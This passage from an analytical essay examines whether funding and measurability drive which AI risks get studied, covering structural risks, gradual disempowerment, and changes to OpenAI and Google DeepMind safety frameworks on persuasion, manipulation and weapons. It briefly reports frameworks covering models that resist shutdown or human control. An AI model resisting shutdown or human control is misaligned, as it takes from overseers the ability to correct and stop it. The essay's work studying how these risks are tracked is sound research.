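There is much less evidence on other parts of structural risk. Bengio and colleagues give systemic risks only two sections, one on jobs and one on personal autonomy. They discuss competition mainly as an obstacle to managing other risks. A company that delays a model for further testing may lose customers to a less careful one, and a country may hesitate to slow its own developers if others carry on. Single cases, such as Uber's decision to switch off emergency braking, support this argument but cannot show how often competition leads companies to cut back on safety. The 272 experts in Saeri, Graham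 and colleagues' *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) nonetheless rated competitive dynamics and the centralisation of power among the five most severe risks.

Some aspects of concentration are easier to measure. According to Bengio and colleagues, about 65% of the notable AI models of 2024 came from the United States and 24% from China. The cost of developing the most advanced models has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, which keeps most newcomers out. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh cite a 2025 finding by the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, that a few suppliers provide the specialised chips, cloud services and pretrained models behind generative AI.

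All these figures describe markets, but the feared harm is what a few companies or governments could do to everyone else with the power that AI gives them. Market share is a poor guide to that. A small company that runs a country's tax system might have much more influence over the government than a company with half the market.

Escalation between states is hardest to observe. Kilian noted that strategic weapons are among the better-studied structural topics, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe described a danger that comes from a government's fear of losing its nuclear weapons, and evidence of that fear would be in war plans and secret discussions. Nuclear crises are also too rare for researchers to compare large numbers of them with and without AI. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh call military applications an important part of AI safety governance but leave them out of their report.

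### Money, methods and access

A shortage of evidence supports the argument about funding only if a lack of money caused it. The table gives the most likely obstacle to research on each part of structural risk.

| Part of structural risk | Existing evidence | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Payroll and hiring records from several countries | Little data on who uses AI, and many other causes to rule out |
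| Reliance on AI | Experiments and a large analysis of conversations | Access to companies' data, and time to follow the same people |
| Racing between developers | Single cases and expert opinion | Access to companies' internal decisions |
| Concentration of power | Market shares, costs and supply chains | No accepted way to get from market share to power |
| Escalation between states | Theory and historical comparisons | Secrecy and the rarity of crises |
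| Gradual loss of human influence | Scenarios | No agreement on what to measure |

Bengio and colleagues list several things researchers lack for studying AI's effects on jobs and autonomy, but they do not mention money. Few sources record which occupations actually use AI, especially outside the United States, so most studies rely on estimates of which jobs AI could affect. Researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy, companies give them little access to real conversations, and many of the products are too new for long-term studies. Bengio and colleagues also say there are no good methods for detecting effects that build up across a whole society.

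A scientific report might routinely leave out budgets, and more funding could produce some of the missing evidence. A funder could pay several thousand people to share their chatbot histories and take regular tests for five years, which would help distinguish a lasting loss of skill from a period of adjustment. It could also fund surveys of AI use by occupation. But a grant doesn't give researchers the right to inspect a company's release decisions or a government's war plans.

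Better access to company data would probably close the evidence gap on racing faster than any other. With testing and release dates, a researcher could check whether companies spend fewer days testing a model when a competitor is about to release one. The risk assessments that Casper and colleagues want companies to publish could supply those dates if the rules required them, so a disclosure rule might produce more evidence on racing than a large grant would.

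Research on gradual disempowerment has more of a problem with method. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) examines two scenarios in detail and finds them "insufficiently sociologically specified". In Kasirzadeh's scenario, many smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, weaken society until it collapses. In the scenario by Kulveit and colleagues, AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government, and institutions gradually stop serving human interests.

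Both scenarios include feedback between different parts of society, but Jedlička objects that this feedback only ever makes matters worse. In the scenarios, society slides towards disaster without serious opposition, although people have often resisted, redirected or slowed new technologies. Jedlička adds that people act on what they believe about AI, whatever it can really do. Just as a rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, the expectation of very powerful AI could cause social upheaval before the technology arrives.

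The criticism affects both how likely these scenarios are and how anyone could test them. If a scenario included resistance, researchers could look for signs of it, such as strikes, new laws or customers who insist on dealing with a person. The scenario would become less believable if resistance proved common and effective. A scenario that leaves resistance out fits almost any observation, because an uneventful year is compatible with both a slow decline and no decline.

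Jedlička's alternative has a similar weakness, since the proposed mechanisms could speed up, reverse or interrupt any trend and so fit even more futures. Jedlička acknowledges that the historical comparisons are mainly illustrative. But sociologists and political scientists already study protest, lobbying and the decline of institutions, and a grant could pay some of them to turn a scenario into dated predictions, probably for much less than the cost of a laboratory trial.

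### What survives of the claim

The existing studies of jobs and reliance on AI show that unfunded categories can produce evidence. But it may still be true that, without dedicated funding, evidence accumulates mainly on the harms that existing records and methods happen to capture, which are not necessarily the most serious. For example, researchers can track the hiring of 22-year-olds month by month but know very little about whether competition has shortened safety tests.

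Incident reports have a similar bias. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh use an OECD database that recorded about 2,700 media-reported AI incidents and hazards in 2024 and about 4,600 in 2025. They warn that changes in news coverage and data collection can affect the totals. Fraud and false content feature prominently because, unlike a slow shift in power, each case has a date and usually a victim. Incident reports also leave out catastrophes of a kind that has never happened.

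Dedicated research makes up for the lack of real-world evidence more in biology than in structural risk. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh compare the evidence for five groups of risk and describe the long-term effects of structural risks as still emerging and the current harm as limited. Real-world evidence of catastrophic risks is also limited, but for those they can draw on tests of dangerous capabilities and expert judgement, and they recommend further tests before companies deploy a system. For harms that build up slowly, they recommend long-term monitoring. This division may be right, because a pandemic could kill millions of people within months, while governments would have years to respond to a weak job market. But monitoring detects a harm only after it has begun, which could be too late if a loss of human influence were hard to reverse.

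## Topics that rose or fell against the money

If attention to AI risks reinforces itself, risks that are easy to measure should stay on the agenda, and unfunded risks should stay off it. A few topics have moved in ways that help test these predictions, though only indirectly, because public documents show which risks companies look for and researchers write about more often than they show who paid.

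### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

An AI model's power to persuade is fairly easy to measure. Researchers ask people for their opinions, have some of them talk to a chatbot that argues for one side, and then ask everyone again. Hackenburg and colleagues published research on AI persuasion in *Science* in December 2025. If attention to a risk reinforces itself, we would expect a company already testing for persuasion to have continued.

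OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangers the company checks for before releasing a model and what it does if it finds them. The first version, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the second version in April 2025. By then, OpenAI's recent models had already reached "medium" risk on persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). If evidence of risk protects a category, these results should have helped keep persuasion in the framework.

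OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) excludes persuasion because OpenAI judged that it was not severe enough. The policy covers only harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as state laws on tracing the origin of AI-generated content. In its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it promised to keep restricting political campaigning with its tools and investigating influence operations. It did not say that persuasion was hard to measure.

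Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe suggested to Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a wider societal and regulatory issue. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, considered dropping the category the one big change that was definitely unacceptable, and objected more generally to defending only against dangers that someone can describe in detail in advance. The next level after "medium" was "high", and under the new rules OpenAI cannot release a model at that level without adequate safeguards. This also gave OpenAI a commercial reason to drop the category, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI acted for that reason.

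### What a danger needs to get on the list

OpenAI now tracks a danger only if it meets five conditions:

1. There is a plausible path from the AI model to severe harm.
2. Tests can measure abilities that closely track that harm.
3. The harm would be severe.
4. Nobody could have caused it in the same way, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
5. The harm would be immediate, or nobody could put it right afterwards.

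Measurability is therefore necessary but not enough, and good experiments could not save persuasion once OpenAI had decided that it was not severe.

OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from its tracked categories to a list of subjects for further research, even though a nuclear weapon could obviously kill thousands of people. It explained that nobody can fully study the danger outside a classified setting, because much of the necessary knowledge is classified, and that an attacker would also need fissile material and specialised equipment. The second reason concerns likelihood, but the first is some of the clearest evidence that measurability affects which risks a company tracks. OpenAI also promised to develop better tests for the subjects on its research list and to give priority to nuclear risks, so the move doesn't necessarily mean that it will neglect them.

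The five conditions would exclude most structural risks. A race between companies, for example, is not an ability that a test can measure in a model. Slow harms also fail the last condition unless they are irreversible. OpenAI could reasonably reply that a policy about releasing models should cover only the dangers that a release decision can affect. If no persuasion score would stop a release, testing for persuasion beforehand does little to inform the decision. But it would be a mistake for funders and outside researchers to treat a company's release policy as a general ranking of AI risks, which it was never meant to be.

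### Google, and a list written in Brussels

Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) added a warning level for "harmful manipulation". A model reaches this level if someone could use the model to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and severe harm would be likely to result. Flynn, King and Dragan explained in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) that the addition built on Google's earlier research into how generative AI manipulates people. Google also told Axios that it had developed a new set of tests (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

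*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Google randomly assigned people to a model instructed to manipulate them, a model without that instruction, or no AI. Some participants made simulated investments, and others chose between dietary supplements. The AI was least effective at influencing people on health, and success on one subject did not predict success on another. Shifts of opinion may be easy to measure, but researchers would therefore need a separate experiment for each situation they worry about. King also warns that behaviour in the laboratory may not predict behaviour outside it.

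Research led to an official category, which led to more research. This sequence fits the loop, but European law could also explain it. Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code requires companies to always assess four risks: loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) listed the same four in August, the month before Google's change.

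Google's September revision added manipulation and expanded its coverage of models that resist human control, which brought its list close to the EU's. It also added "systemic risk", a term from the EU's law, to its rules for updating the document. Flynn and colleagues credit research, outside experts and evolving best practice for the changes and don't mention the EU's code, so the code's influence is an inference, but it explains the timing at least as well as the research does.

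OpenAI put harmful manipulation back on its list of risks to meet European and Californian legal requirements, without any new finding about persuasion. It did this in a separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also uses a much lower bar for severe harm that includes contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. But OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory. It defines three levels of danger for each of the other three risks and none for manipulation, which it thinks companies can handle better by monitoring models after release.

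Google's studies, which had more than 10,000 participants, did not change the topic's standing much either. In April 2026, a few weeks after King described the studies, Google added a lower warning level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, to catch less extreme dangers sooner. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* contains no such level for manipulation and still describes research on the subject as nascent. The studies apparently did not change Google's view that costly security measures are harder to justify for manipulation, because it does harm more slowly and society can defend itself.

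The risks that OpenAI kept on its list have continued to generate work. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework again because its Astra model had come close to the critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI was also introducing monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%. More spending followed an alarming result in a tracked category, which is consistent with a self-reinforcing loop, but a model that nears a critical threshold for hacking is a good reason to spend more on security even without one.

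Companies' safety policies provide stronger evidence for the loop. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to search for previously unknown risks, and concentrated on categories chosen in advance, such as weapons and cyberattacks. A company that tests only for the dangers on its list will mostly find evidence about those dangers. The paper scored written commitments, though, and a company may do more in practice than it promises.

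### A topic that began with an argument

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence as AI takes over people's roles. It is hard to measure, so if funding and evidence reinforce each other, we would expect it to have stayed obscure. Kulveit and colleagues set out the idea in a conceptual paper in January 2025.

Within about a year and a half, it was an established subject of debate. Jedlička counts it among a new class of gradual scenarios and cites four accounts from 2025, including Kulveit and colleagues'. Some of the people behind these ideas also held influential positions. Kasirzadeh, who wrote another of the four accounts, and Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the original paper with Kulveit, were all in the writing group for the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues, whose advisory panel includes nominees from more than 30 countries.

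Empirical work came later. The analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations, which its researchers linked to gradual disempowerment, appeared in 2026. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) is a theoretical paper that builds on Kulveit and colleagues. Sahoo wrote it as a fellow of a mentoring programme for alignment researchers in Cambridge and thanks several financial supporters. In this case money followed the argument, but one case doesn't show how often that happens.

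Funding that came before the argument is harder to rule out. Duvenaud works at the University of Toronto, and a university salary can support work on a new idea without a grant for that topic. The Matthew effect may also have helped, since the same argument from a less well-known group might have attracted little notice.

Sahoo's paper also describes self-reinforcing attention, but in governments that rely on very advanced AI. Sahoo argues that systems that reward attention push institutions towards visible crises. Staff who could have prevented slower harms move to emergency work or leave, and the institution eventually loses the ability to plan ahead. In a simulation, people's capacity to govern falls beyond recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years if governments adopt the usual remedies. These figures follow from the model's assumptions, so they are not evidence that the process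 is happening. Sahoo proposes legally protected budgets for prevention that could not be spent on crises. A research funder could do something similar by reserving money for neglected risks, whatever the latest papers report.

Gradual disempowerment has so far gained more attention than evidence. Its rise contradicts the prediction that an unmeasured risk will remain invisible, but less than two years is too short to show that the interest will last. Interest in the H1N1 flu strain, for example, rose quickly and then faded. If funders lose patience with gradual disempowerment because it yields few measurable results, its decline will fit the loop hypothesis even though its initial rise did not.

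### Chatbots and mental health

Evidence of harm to chatbot users' mental health also did not depend entirely on research grants, because the harm reached the public through news reports and lawsuits. A lawsuit over such harm needs a victim, a lawyer and a record of the conversation, but no research funder. In October 2024, for example, a mother in Florida sued the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son.

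Companies were measuring the problem soon after the lawsuits, and perhaps before. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it continued to study the "relational capabilities" of its models, including their effects on emotional well-being. Some of that work was already under way, so the date does not show that lawsuits prompted it. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues cited an OpenAI estimate of how many ChatGPT users show heightened emotional attachment. These dates cover only OpenAI's research on its own product. Outside grants may have begun earlier or later, and if they began well before the lawsuits, this topic would be much weaker evidence against the loop.

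The topic rose even though it does not fit the categories that companies use for severe risks. OpenAI's legal document gives more than 50 deaths in a single incident as an example of severe harm. That threshold suits explosions and epidemics, but suicides after conversations with a chatbot happen separately, so a company that relied on that threshold alone could miss hundreds of them.

This case goes against the claim that unfunded categories yield no evidence, but it fits the urn models, in which reports from outside can break the loop. Lawsuits can also force a company to hand over internal documents, which a grant cannot do, but they are a poor guide to how common the harm is. With more than a billion people using AI, some users would have a mental health crisis in any given week even if chatbots had no effect. Finding out whether chatbots make such crises more common requires funding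 a study that compares users with similar people who don't use them.

### Chemical weapons, the closest match to biological ones

Chemical and biological weapons raise much the same worry, that a chatbot could help someone make a weapon they could not make alone. Bengio and colleagues report that evaluations of chemical risk have received relatively less attention, but they don't explain why. The loop would produce this gap if biology had an early lead, but differences in severity and ease of study could also explain it.

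OpenAI says in a footnote that it builds safeguards against both chemical and biological weapons but gives priority to biological tests because biological threats could be worse. It then uses the biological results to judge the whole chemical and biological category. The difference in severity is real, since a disease, unlike a poison gas, can spread from person to person. OpenAI thinks a new agent as dangerous as the worst known pathogens could cause millions of deaths.

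Past attacks alone would not justify putting biology first. In 1995, members of a Japanese cult killed more than a dozen people by releasing the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, and the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five. The argument from severity depends on how bad a future biological attack could be. It is reasonable, but it relies more on judgement than on reported evidence.

Ease of study explains less of the difference in attention between chemical and biological risks. By 2023, researchers had built language models that plan chemistry experiments, and Active Site has suggested extending its laboratory trials to chemical synthesis. A test with a harmless substitute chemical might be no harder to design than one with a harmless virus, though the laboratory would still have to handle toxic or flammable materials safely.

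Early funding probably helped biology get more attention than chemical weapons, because some of the people who now test AI came from older biosecurity work. A summary of Google DeepMind's first safety framework (2024) lists biosecurity but does not mention chemical weapons. By September 2025, Google covered both. But a company worried mainly about pandemics would also have started with biology, so this order does not show whether the cause was early funding or the severity of the risk. OpenAI listed chemical weapons from the start and still put biological tests first, which suggests that listed risks do not all get equal attention.

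Another reason to do fewer chemical tests is that they may add little useful information. If OpenAI adds safeguards against both kinds of weapon as soon as a model does well on the biological tests, a chemical test changes its decision only when a model becomes dangerous in chemistry first. Nobody can know how likely that is without some chemical testing. An easy check would be to give several generations of models both sets of tests. If the scores rise together, companies can reasonably keep using biology as a stand-in. If they don't, companies that skip chemical tests are missing information they would want.

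### How often the prediction held

Three of the six outcomes considered here fit the loop's prediction. Google added manipulation as a risk category after researching it, OpenAI stopped tracking nuclear weapons partly because it could not study them fully, and chemical weapons received less testing than biological ones. European law, physical barriers and differences in severity could explain these outcomes without a loop. The other three did not fit the prediction. OpenAI dropped persuasion, gradual disempowerment became prominent, and chatbots' effects on mental health came to public attention through the courts.

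These six cases were picked for contrast, so three out of six can't be read as a success rate. Picking cyberattacks, biological weapons and a few forgotten risks instead could make the loop seem to hold almost every time. To estimate a rate, a researcher would have to start with a complete list of risks from, say, 2023, including those that nobody has written about since, and record the funding, evidence and attention that each one received every year.
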